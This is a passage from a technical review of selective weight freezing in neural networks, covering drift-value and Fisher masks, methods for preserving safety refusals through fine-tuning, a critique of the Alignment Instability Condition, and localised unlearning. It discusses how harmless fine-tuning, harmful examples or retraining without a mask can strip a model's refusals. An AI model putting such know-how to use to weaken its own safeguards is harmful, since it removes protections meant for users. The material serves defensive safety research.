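EWC and AGFT protect weights, but a neuron's output also depends on its inputs. The example neuron's output was 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. If both weights stay frozen but training changes an earlier layer so that the second input rises to 0.8, the output becomes 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8.

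Aguilar designed Guarded Freezing, published in September 2026, around this problem. The method uses one score when training can block such input changes and another when it can't.

The blocking technique comes from DEFT, which Mobahi and Bartlett introduced in 2026 with HOPE, a mathematical framework for measuring what neurons contribute. DEFT removes every connection from a trainable neuron into a frozen one. It keeps connections in the other direction, so the trainable neurons can still use the frozen neurons' outputs. The frozen neurons lose some of their previous inputs, so they must be able to perform the old task largely by themselves.

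To choose them, Guarded Freezing starts with HOPE's measure of a neuron's contribution, called its capacity:

capacity = norm of its outgoing weights × root-mean-square activation

removal-value = number of neurons × capacity ÷ (total capacity of the layer − capacity)

In a layer of 1,000 neurons with a total capacity of 1,000, a neuron with a capacity of 1 has a removal-value of about 1, and one with a capacity of 10 has a removal-value of 10.1. The removal-value is roughly the neuron's capacity divided by the average capacity of the others, so it ranks neurons within a layer in the same order as capacity does. DEFT uses a similar score but calculates it while removing neurons one by one, starting with the smallest capacity.

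Aguilar tested the scores on VGG-8, a small image classifier trained on 20 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs. The network then learned to read house numbers, with 40% or 70% of its neurons frozen. Accuracy on the new task was between 80% and 82% in every run below. Accuracy on the old task, where guessing gives 5%, varied widely:

| How the frozen neurons were chosen | 40% frozen, paths cut | 40% frozen, paths kept | 70% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths kept |
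|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-value | 18.5% | 6.7% | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| DEFT | 13.9% | 6.2% | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| Random | 5.0% | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

To preserve old abilities, the method had to both choose the neurons well and cut the paths through which changes could reach them. Freezing well-chosen neurons without cutting those paths preserved almost nothing, and cutting the paths into randomly chosen neurons preserved little.

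However, simply training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate retained 32.6%, more than any run at the smaller budget, where 40% of neurons were frozen, and new-task accuracy was similar. Aguilar did not combine that lower rate with freezing in this comparison, so the near-total forgetting with paths kept might be specific to the high rate.

Removal-value's 5.2-point lead over DEFT may not generalize. On a second pair of tasks, both from CIFAR, Aguilar compared the methods at equal new-task accuracy. Removal-value beat random selection by 27 to 30 points on a combined measure of retention and acquisition, but its lead over DEFT was only 0.8 to 2.2 points and could have been noise.

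### Choosing what to freeze in a language model

Cutting the paths doesn't work in a transformer, because every block reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. A change in one block's output can therefore reach all later blocks. When Aguilar froze 40% of the feed-forward neurons in a language model, choosing them by removal-value preserved no more of the old abilities than choosing them at random.

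Guarded Freezing therefore tries to limit the disturbance at its source. Aguilar measured which parts of a fine-tuned model had changed the inputs to frozen neurons, and attention accounted for about half of the change. The method freezes all attention weights, then selects feed-forward weights with the following score:

drift-value = average squared input × squared gain

The gain measures how strongly a change in the neuron's signal affects the next matrix's output. As with the Fisher information, the formula doesn't include the weight's current value. The score assumes that training changes all weights by similar amounts in unrelated directions, which is roughly how Adam behaves.

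With a gain of 1, the example neuron's weights have drift-values of 4 and 0.25, the same as their true Fisher scores. In a larger network the two scores differ, because drift-value uses the gain in place of the Fisher's gradient of the loss. Drift-value needs only a forward pass over unlabelled text.

The main language test taught Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, 150 invented facts over 40 epochs. Acquisition was the share of facts it could pick out from nine wrong answers. Retention was its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of general ability, where guessing gives about 0.25. Each scored or random mask froze about 35% of the feed-forward weights as well as all of the attention weights. Averages over nine runs were:

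| What was frozen | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention only | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random mask | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and RIA mask | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Attention and Wanda mask | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention and Source-Shielded Updates columns | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Attention and drift-value mask | 0.502 | 0.990 |
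| Attention and Fisher mask | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Full fine-tuning left the model close to guessing on its worst test. Guarded Freezing raised retention by 0.239 over that result. Freezing attention added 0.093, freezing random feed-forward weights added 0.070, and choosing those weights by drift-value instead of at random added the last 0.076. This selection accounted for about a third of the gain, though the shares could have been different if Aguilar had added the parts in another order.

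RIA and Wanda, two pruning scores that use the weight's size, did worse than drift-value and the Fisher, which don't use it. This supports the earlier argument for using sensitivity scores when weights will move only a little. The top three are too close to rank confidently.

The size of the inputs seems to matter most. Ranking weights by average squared input alone retained 0.492 in a closely matched run, compared with 0.500 for full drift-value. This may explain why Source-Shielded Updates, the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, came so close, since each column it freezes contains the weights that multiply one input.

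Drift-value also beat random selection on five other models, by between 0.029 and 0.152. The gain was usually larger where freezing attention had left more damage to repair. Aguilar summarises this as a rule:

gain from selection ≈ 0.32 × (retention before fine-tuning − retention with attention frozen)

For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the remaining loss was 0.313, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.100. The measured gain was 0.099. The rule fits other cases less well, with gains between 0.20 and 0.46 times the remaining loss. Still, it suggests that selecting weights helps little when training causes little forgetting.

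### Rounding also freezes weights

The 35% budget comes from rounding in bf16, a 16-bit number format that is often used in training and has only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.04 can change only in steps of about 0.00024, so an update of 0.0001 leaves it unchanged. Aguilar estimated that rounding would erase typical updates to 35.2% of Qwen3-1.7B's feed-forward weights, mainly the largest ones, and adopted that share as the budget.

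The runs in the table used stochastic rounding, which preserves small updates on average, so that the masks alone determined which weights were frozen. Under ordinary rounding, retention was already 0.498 with attention frozen. A random mask raised it to 0.536 and drift-value raised it to 0.564, so selection added 0.028, compared with 0.076 under stochastic rounding. On another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, selection added nothing. The benefit in ordinary bf16 training is therefore likely to be smaller than the main results suggest.

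The number format also affects the comparison with LoRA. On Qwen2.5-1.5B in ordinary bf16, Guarded Freezing retained 0.625 and LoRA 0.572, and both learned almost the same share of the facts. On Qwen3-1.7B in the same format, Guarded Freezing retained 0.564, and a LoRA run in the full results retained 0.513 after learning 99% of the facts. Guarded Freezing therefore seems to have an advantage of about 0.05 on both models. The paper says the methods can't be compared this way on Qwen3-1.7B because LoRA learned only 16% of the facts, but that figure comes from a run with a learning rate five times as high.

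### Calibration text and longer training

The drift-value and Fisher scores in the main test came from 12 short English prompts. When Aguilar repeated the scoring with different text, the two drift-value masks overlapped by 89% and the two Fisher masks by 69%. Raising the sample from 8 to 512 blocks of text made both scores more consistent but hardly changed retention, which went from 0.499 to 0.502 for drift-value and from 0.510 to 0.512 for Fisher.

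Masks based on randomly chosen tokens retained about as much as masks based on real text, with a difference of 0.002 for drift-value and 0.012 for the Fisher. This is evidence against the idea that the scores identify weights specific to English or to general knowledge. The scores may mostly reflect which inputs are large regardless of the text. The result also casts some doubt on the earlier inference that the choice of calibration data explains why Source-Shielded Updates beat a method that scores weights on the new language.

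In longer runs, drift-value outperformed the Fisher on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its lead grew from 0.002 after 40 epochs to 0.010 after 80 and 0.043 after 160, but recomputing the Fisher mask during training removed the gap. Three other models showed no clear difference after 160 epochs. The masks slowed forgetting but did not stop it. With the drift-value mask, Qwen2.5-1.5B's retention fell from 0.642 before fine-tuning to 0.524 after 40 epochs and 0.443 after 160.

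### A larger gain in a vision transformer

Selection made a bigger difference when Aguilar taught a 29-million-weight version of DINOv3, an image model, to recognise 3D objects from point clouds. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on photographs from 0.728 to 0.025. Photograph accuracy was 0.097 with attention frozen, 0.187 when a random mask was added, and 0.440 when a drift-value mask replaced the random one. Choosing weights by drift value rather than at random therefore accounted for about 60% of the total gain over full fine-tuning. Accuracy on point clouds was at least 0.87 throughout.

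These runs were deliberately destructive, using ten times the standard learning rate and three times as many epochs. At three times the standard learning rate, freezing attention left only 0.074 of image accuracy to recover, and drift-value did no better than a random mask.

Adding new neurons preserved more of the old ability than any mask did. Aguilar froze the whole original model, widened each feed-forward layer by 10%, and trained only the new neurons. Image accuracy stayed at 0.725, while point-cloud accuracy reached 0.868, slightly below the 0.882 achieved with drift-value. Adding neurons looks like the better choice for this task if a slightly larger model is acceptable.

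### Whether the Fisher fails in language models

Liu and colleagues blame EWC's poor results on poor estimates of the Fisher in large language models. Aguilar's results contradict this. The Fisher mask had the highest retention on Qwen3-1.7B, beating the random mask by 0.085, and came within 0.017 of drift-value on all six models.

The EWC results of Liu and colleagues look more like the effect of a badly set penalty. On GPT-2, EWC scored 0.24 on the last task, compared with 10.58 for plain sequential training. Forgetting can't explain failure on a task the model has just been trained on. Poor importance scores wouldn't normally cause it either, since Aguilar's models learned 99% of the new facts even with random masks. Fisher scores that were too small would have weakened the penalty and produced results close to those of sequential training.

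A penalty that is too strong could stop the model from learning or make training unstable. The penalty adds λ × Fisher to the curvature of the loss for each weight, which lowers the highest stable learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent becomes unstable for any weight with λ × Fisher above 20,000. Liu and colleagues don't report their λ or any search for a good value.

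In the image experiments, Aguilar's own EWC baseline seems to have the opposite fault, a penalty too weak to have any effect. It retained 6.09% on the old task and reached 93.69% on the new one, while full fine-tuning gave 6.04% and 93.66%.

Fisher scores can be a good guide to which weights to freeze even when EWC is hard to tune, because a mask depends only on the ranking of the scores. Putting Fisher scores, scaled like the LRP scores, through AGFT's gate would test the claim directly. Liu and colleagues did not run that comparison, and Aguilar did not test LRP.

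## Freezing safety-related weights during fine-tuning

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training data are harmless, as it weakens other abilities the model learned earlier. Freezing or constraining safety-related weights often prevents much of this loss, but nobody has shown that it prevents all of the loss.

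### How harmless data weakens refusals

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model on harmless tasks. Before this training, the model complied with 1.5% of harmful test requests. After five epochs of school mathematics it complied with 7.6%, and after 20 epochs with 14.5%. Training on database queries raised compliance more, to 28.5% after five epochs and 45.0% after 20.

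Fine-tuning on everyday instructions can have the same effect. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary questions and answers. Its compliance with harmful requests on one safety test rose from 3.5% to 51.0%. They address this by filtering the training data rather than freezing weights.

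Fine-tuning damages safety much more in some models than in others. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's average from 1.24 to 3.42, but a small Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38.

Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient for a new task with the gradient for refusing harmful requests and found that the two often pointed in partly opposite directions, even when the new task was mathematics or code. When they do, a training step that improves the model's mathematics also makes its refusals slightly worse, and the effect builds up over many steps.

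### Separating safety from general importance

To find safety-related weights, researchers compute scores on harmful requests paired with refusals. Some high-scoring weights may matter for every kind of text, and contrasting these scores with scores on ordinary prompts, for example by subtraction, moves such weights down the ranking. Suppose one weight scores 10 on refusals and 9 on ordinary prompts, and another scores 6 and 1. The first has the higher safety score, but the differences are 1 and 5, so the second ranks higher because it is more specific to safety.

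Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, measured how specific an uncontrasted score is to safety. They selected the 10% of weights with the largest gradients on refusals. These weights received 32.1% of the total squared input on new safety examples and 28.7% on new mathematics problems. So the mask mostly covered weights with large inputs on any text, which fits Aguilar's finding that masks computed from random tokens worked almost as well as masks computed from real text.

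### Freezing whole layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compare the network's internal signals instead of weight scores. They put every question into the same template, so the last token is always the same and its signal starts out identical. At each layer, they measure the angle between this token's signals for two ordinary questions, then for an ordinary question and a malicious one. The two angles are about equal in the early layers. In the middle layers, the angle between ordinary and malicious questions becomes larger, which suggests that the model has begun to tell them apart. For three of the models, the versions from before safety training showed no such gap.

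The gap gives only a rough location. To refine it, they multiply all the weights in a range of layers by a constant near 1 and count how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses. Scaling layers 6 to 14 of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model by 1.15 raised refusals from 169 to 297 out of 721, more than scaling any other range they tried, so they called those nine of the model's 32 layers its "safety layers".

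Their method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), freezes the safety layers and trains the rest. The table shows results after training on ordinary instructions. The harmful rate is the share of 520 malicious questions that the model answered, and the task score measures overlap with reference answers.

| Model | Harmful rate before | After full fine-tuning | After SPPFT | Task score, full | Task score, SPPFT |
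|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 0.277 | 0.285 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 0.270 | 0.248 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.318 | 0.322 |

On average, the harmful rate rose by 3.5 points with SPPFT and by 25.5 points with full fine-tuning. Scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, differed by at most 1.2 points between the two methods. Freezing other blocks of adjacent layers did not preserve safety, so the choice of layers seems to matter, not just the number of frozen weights.

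Protection weakens when the training data include harmful content. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama 2's harmful rate was 7.9% under SPPFT and 26.0% under full fine-tuning. With 200 added, the rates were 68.3% and 93.5%.

Freezing smaller units works less well. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that freezing the identified safety neurons does not reliably preserve safety behaviour through later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that these scattered neurons may have more to do with understanding text than with safety. A frozen neuron's output also changes when its inputs do, as the previous section explained. SPPFT partly shares this weakness because it still trains the layers below the frozen block.

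### Penalising movement in sensitive directions

AlignGuard-LoRA constrains directions, which are combinations of weights. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) compute a Fisher matrix that, unlike the diagonal Fisher, includes interactions between weights. They treat the directions with the highest values in this matrix as safety-critical and split each LoRA update into a part along those directions and a remainder. The training loss penalises the first part in proportion to its Fisher values. In their example, two directions have values of 9 and 1, so moving 0.1 along each adds 0.09 and 0.01 to the penalty, respectively. Further terms restrain the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

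AlignGuard-LoRA fine-tuned Llama 3 on standard language tasks and measured the share of unsafe prompts the model refused and the probability that its output was toxic. In the best case, its method reduced the loss of safety by 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning. The method's average GLUE score was within a few points of full fine-tuning.

It is also unclear why the method should protect safety in particular. The paper defines its Fisher matrix on the loss for the new task, so the highest values mark directions that matter to that task. Das and colleagues found that even small updates along these directions reduced refusals, but these may be directions in which any change has a large effect. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this ambiguity by computing the Fisher matrix on the old task. Comparing the method with a penalty of equal strength on random directions would show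 how much the Fisher matrix adds.

### Masks compared with other constraints

Kim and colleagues argue for freezing combinations of weights instead of single weights. If a neuron's two inputs are always equal on harmful requests, its response to them depends only on the sum of its two weights. Freezing one weight doesn't keep that sum constant, because the other can still change. Their method, WSR-Tune, would rewrite the pair as a sum and a difference, freeze the sum, and train the difference. In a real layer, it finds the main patterns in the inputs on safety examples, rewrites the weights in terms of those patterns, and freezes the 10% of the new coefficients with the largest safety gradients.

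The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics. Harmful compliance in the table is averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

| Method | Constraint | Harmful compliance | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| SafeInstr | Safety examples mixed into the data | 13.6% | 38.4% |
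| SEAL | Training examples selected for safety | 12.8% | 38.9% |
| Resta | Safety correction added after training | 10.6% | 36.9% |
| Lisa | Alternating safety and task training, with a penalty on movement | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Single-weight mask | Weights with high safety scores frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | Rewritten coefficients frozen | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| SafeDelta | Weight changes edited after training | 5.6% | 19.8% |
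| AsFT | Penalty based on an alignment direction | 5.3% | 19.7% |

The plain mask reduced harmful compliance by 11.6 points, compared with 13.9 for WSR-Tune, and kept 1.4 points more mathematics accuracy. When Kim and colleagues replaced their new coordinates with two alternatives that used the same input patterns, harmful compliance was 8.2% and 8.4%, so the advantage over a plain mask may be closer to one point than two. The two methods with the lowest harmful compliance lost about half the model's mathematics accuracy.

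Freezing 1% of the rewritten coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%, with compliance of 6.8%. Either a few coefficients account for most of the benefit, or training in the new coordinates helps by itself. The second is possible because Adam scales each coefficient's step separately, so changing the coordinates changes the training. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show whether they help by themselves.

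Zhang and colleagues recompute their constraint at every training step. Their method, SPF, computes a gradient for the new task and a safety gradient from a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it removes the parts of the task gradient that lie along the safety gradient's main directions. After training on database queries with SPF, Llama 3.1 complied with none of the harmful test requests and scored 98.0% on the task. With ordinary fine-tuning, it complied with 28.5% of the harmful requests and scored 98.3%.

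The model fine-tuned with SPF is safer than it was before training, which wouldn't happen if SPF only prevented fine-tuning from reducing safety. The improvement is probably because SPF removes task updates only when they conflict with safety and keeps those that happen to help it.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

In February 2026, Springer and colleagues argued that updates that start out harmless can later turn toward safety-critical directions. They measure alignment by the log-probability the model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals. For small changes to the weights, the Fisher matrix on those responses determines how much alignment is lost. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the model is most sensitive.

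Fine-tuning follows the gradient, which changes as the weights move, so it may move a model along the sensitive directions much more than a random update would. In a model with a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random update would put on average only a ten-millionth of its squared movement along those directions.

A model meets the Alignment Instability Condition when three things hold:

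1. A few directions carry nearly all the sensitivity. Each of their eigenvalues is at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to those directions, so the part of it that lies along them has length at most ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward them. Let g be the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives, and P the operation that keeps only the sensitive part of a vector. After weighting by the square root of the Fisher matrix, P × H × g must have length at least γ.

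The third condition comes from expanding the path of gradient descent, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps:

change in weights ≈ −t × g + ½ × t² × H × g

The first term has almost no sensitive part, but the second does, and it grows with the square of t.

For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, where x and y are two weights that start at zero and only y affects safety. At first, the gradient is −1 for x and 0 for y, so only x moves. As x grows, the gradient for y, which is −0.2x, is no longer zero, so y begins to move too. It reaches about 0.1 at t = 1 and about 0.4 at t = 2. If the loss of alignment is 5y², it grows from about 0.05 to about 0.8 over that time.

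Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss of alignment by 16. This is the paper's main result, that under the three conditions alignment loss grows at least with the fourth power of training time early in training:

alignment loss ≥ roughly γ² × t⁴ ÷ 8

However, the proof is incomplete. It subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times t³, which exceeds the t⁴ term when t is small. With γ and the constant both equal to 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0000125 − 0.001, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss has no such error term.

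The evidence for the conditions is also incomplete. Springer and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues dominated in two models, but they estimated each Fisher matrix from only 100 responses. If each response supplies one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be above zero, so the small sample would explain some of the concentration. They did not measure the third condition because it takes too much computation. Instead, they scored how far each finished update lay along sensitive directions. Higher scores mostly went with more harmful models after full fine-tuning, but had no clear relation to harmfulness after LoRA.

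The conflicts that Zhang and colleagues measured suggest that the second condition often fails as well, in which case damage begins immediately and does not require curvature. Their results also show no fourth-power growth, since harmful compliance rose faster in the first five epochs of database training than in the next 15. However, they measured a different quantity from the one in the theorem, and they measured it well after the early period the theorem covers.

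### Whether the argument covers masks

The theorem describes training in which every weight is free to move, so it does not directly show that freezing fails. In the two-weight example, freezing y keeps it at zero however strong the curvature is. More generally, a mask changes the second term of the expansion to:

½ × t² × mask × H × mask × g

If the mask freezes every weight involved in the sensitive directions, this term has no sensitive part and the drift disappears.

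Real masks leave part of the sensitive directions trainable. A sensitive direction can combine thousands of weights, and if a mask freezes only some of them, the others can still move along it. In the mask that Kim and colleagues examined, the trainable weights still received 67.9% of the squared input on safety examples. The argument therefore still applies to the trainable part, but how strongly curvature pushes on that part is unknown.

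Blocking whole directions at every step keeps the weights from moving along the original sensitive directions. It can still fail if the sensitive directions shift during training (discussed in a later section). Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continually updating the blocked directions would avoid this problem.

SPF does update the safety-related weights, and Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much this increases safety loss. If each step is at right angles to the safety gradient, safety loss rises per step by at most an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the limit on the total increase. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and an accurate safety gradient, but their experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update and can restore some of the movement SPF removed.

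### What freezing offers without a guarantee

A defender of freezing can reply that most fine-tuning isn't an attack. A company training a model on mathematics wants to avoid accidentally making it less safe. A mask that cuts harmful compliance from 20.8% to 9.2% while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point is useful for this, even if some damage to safety remains. The company can test the model afterwards and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

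Freezing offers much less protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can train without the mask. A provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data can enforce the mask, but the SPPFT results show that protection weakens as the share of harmful examples grows.

Freezing also works alongside other defences. One of these, SafeInstr, mixes safety examples into the training data. In the Llama 2 mathematics experiment, adding WSR-Tune to SafeInstr reduced harmful compliance from 13.6% to 9.5% and raised mathematics accuracy from 38.4% to 39.3%. With the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, harmful compliance fell from 5.8% to 2.9%.

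## Updating selected weights to remove knowledge

Unlearning trains a model to lose specified knowledge, such as a person's phone number or the details of a dangerous pathogen, while keeping the rest. Many unlearning methods score each weight by its importance to the unwanted knowledge and train only the high-scoring weights. This often improves results on standard tests, but it's much less clear that the scores identify the weights that store the knowledge.

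### Forget sets and retain sets

The developer supplies a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep. Training then minimises a combined loss:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, and λ sets its weight. The forget loss varies between methods. Gradient difference uses the negative of the ordinary loss, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. That loss has no lower limit, and minimising it too far can badly damage the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is more stable and treats the unwanted answers as rejected ones. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know".

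The retain loss directly protects only the knowledge its examples cover. If a developer removes biology knowledge and uses history articles as the retain set, the loss does not directly protect chemistry. Freezing most of the weights could protect chemistry without any chemistry examples, provided that the biology knowledge is stored in a fairly small group of weights that do little else. If the two subjects share weights, training those weights to remove biology can also damage chemistry.

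### WAGLE's score

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a score for each weight that uses both the forget set and the retain set. The score is based on how much the forget loss would change if the weight were multiplied by a factor slightly different from 1 and the model then readjusted to keep performing well on the retain set. This is a two-level optimisation, because measuring the change requires first solving for the readjusted weights.

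Suppose the factor changes from 1 to 1 + μ. By the chain rule, the change in the forget loss is approximately:

μ × (weight + readjustment) × forget gradient

The readjustment here is the rate at which the weight's best value for the retain set changes with the factor. Computing it exactly requires second derivatives for the whole network, so Jia and colleagues approximate it as −retain gradient ÷ γ. The constant γ stands in for the curvature of the retain loss, which they assume is the same for every weight. Dropping μ, which is also the same for every weight, gives the score:

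score = (weight − retain gradient ÷ γ) × forget gradient

WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute value of this score and trains the highest-ranked ones.

Changing γ can reverse the ranking. Suppose the example neuron's weights of 0.1 and 2.0 have forget gradients of 2.4 and 0.6, and both have a retain gradient of 0.3. With γ at 1, the scores are −0.48 and 1.02, so the large weight ranks first by absolute score. With γ at 0.1, the scores are −6.96 and −0.6, so the small weight ranks first.

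Jia and colleagues set γ to 10,000 or more for two of their tasks, which makes the score almost identical to weight times forget gradient. For the other two, they set it to 0.000001, so a weight of 0.02 influences the score less than any retain gradient above 0.00000002. The score is then mostly the product of the two gradients, and the top-ranked weights are those with large gradients on both the forget and retain sets. This is surprising for a method meant to spare retained knowledge.

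The derivation of WAGLE's formula is also weaker than it looks, so the method is better understood as a rule of thumb that needs experiments to justify it. If the factor doubles a weight, the readjustment can halve it again, leaving the network unchanged. Solving the two-level problem exactly would therefore give every weight a score of zero, as long as the retain loss has a single best solution. The formula gives nonzero scores because its approximation leaves out this compensation.

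### Gains from WAGLE

The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark built on profiles of invented authors. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had learned the profiles and then had to forget 10% of them. The table's forgetting and utility scores each average several measures, and higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.245 for forgetting and 0.904 for utility.

| Forget loss | Weights trained | Forgetting | Utility |
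|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | All | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| Gradient difference | Random mask | 0.495 | 0.809 |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE mask | 0.535 | 0.813 |
| NPO | All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| NPO | Random mask | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| NPO | WAGLE mask | 0.960 | 0.619 |
| PO | All | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| PO | Random mask | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| PO | WAGLE mask | 0.742 | 0.894 |

WAGLE beat both alternatives on both measures with every forget loss, but mostly by 0.04 or less. Its lead was larger for utility under NPO, where it beat the random mask by 0.196. A random mask that covers most of the model should behave much like full training, but it scored 0.139 lower than full training here, so utility under NPO may depend heavily on the training settings.

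The gains were larger on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. The original model, a Zephyr with 7 billion weights, scored 58.2% on the MMLU exam questions. Unlearning with gradient difference reduced that score to 44.6% when all the weights were trainable and to 55.3% with WAGLE, which also removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge. With NPO, the scores were 37.5% and 50.3%. Jia and colleagues did not test a random mask on WMDP, but a later section covers such a comparison on the biology questions.

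WAGLE worked best when it trained 80% to 95% of the weights. This result gives little support to the idea that a small group of weights holds the unwanted knowledge. In practice, WAGLE protects the model by freezing the 5% to 20% of weights with the lowest scores.

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) restricts training more tightly, to the attention layers and only the feed-forward neurons that score highly on the forget set. With this neuron mask, Llama 2 still answered 20% of the forget questions in TOFU correctly, compared with 10.25% without it, but its accuracy on the retain set was 78.0% instead of 72.25%. The paper's combined score was almost the same for both runs, at 0.796. The mask may simply have made the model change less, and the main results include no random mask to test this.

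### Training the layers that look up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that some ways of locating knowledge make removal much less robust than training the whole model does. They tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about which sports athletes play.

Two of their methods look for components that affect the final answer. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, restores one component's normal signal, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Attribution patching, described earlier, approximates this kind of test with gradients.

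Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the internal signals at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so the researchers trained only the feed-forward blocks in that range.

The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport after it was trained to forget every basketball player. The multiple-choice questions test whether the forgetting carries over to a format not used in training.

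| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

Edits guided by attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt, but the model retained most of the answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that such methods select later components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Disabling those components leaves the fact in the model, where other components can still use it. In a related experiment, they trained models to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes could still read each athlete's correct sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

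They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup blocks. In the full results, however, training the whole model or randomly chosen parts was competitive on this test. The evidence that editing the fact-lookup blocks is better than not localising comes mainly from the multiple-choice questions.

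The random control is also weak. Training random parts of the model failed to make it forget even on the original prompt, which suggests that the updates were too small. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on which parts they trained, but for the random parts they reused the rate from causal tracing instead of searching for a separate one.

### Whether location predicts the best place to edit

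A year earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had cast doubt on causal tracing. They used it to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, stored each of 652 facts the model had learned. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer.

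Edits did not work better in layers with stronger tracing results, as they would if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure probably reflects the last layer more than the others. Average success was above 96% in every other layer Hase and colleagues tested, which also left little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

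They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. If so, a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This is compatible with the results of Guo and colleagues, who trained the same range of early layers for every athlete. Hase and colleagues likewise found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result for each fact to choose the layer.

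In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined the same assumption for unlearning. They revisited existing localised methods, then ran controlled experiments to test whether confining updates to particular weights makes unlearning more effective. They concluded that effective unlearning does not require changing one fixed set of weights. Similarly, in adaptation, Circuit Fine-Tuning and GPS chose almost unrelated weights but reached similar accuracy.

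If updating any of many different sets of weights gives good results on a forget set, those results can't show that an attribution score identified the weights that store the knowledge. Training might have suppressed the answer by changing other weights. A later section covers unlearning that hides knowledge instead of removing it.

### Why one score can't grade another

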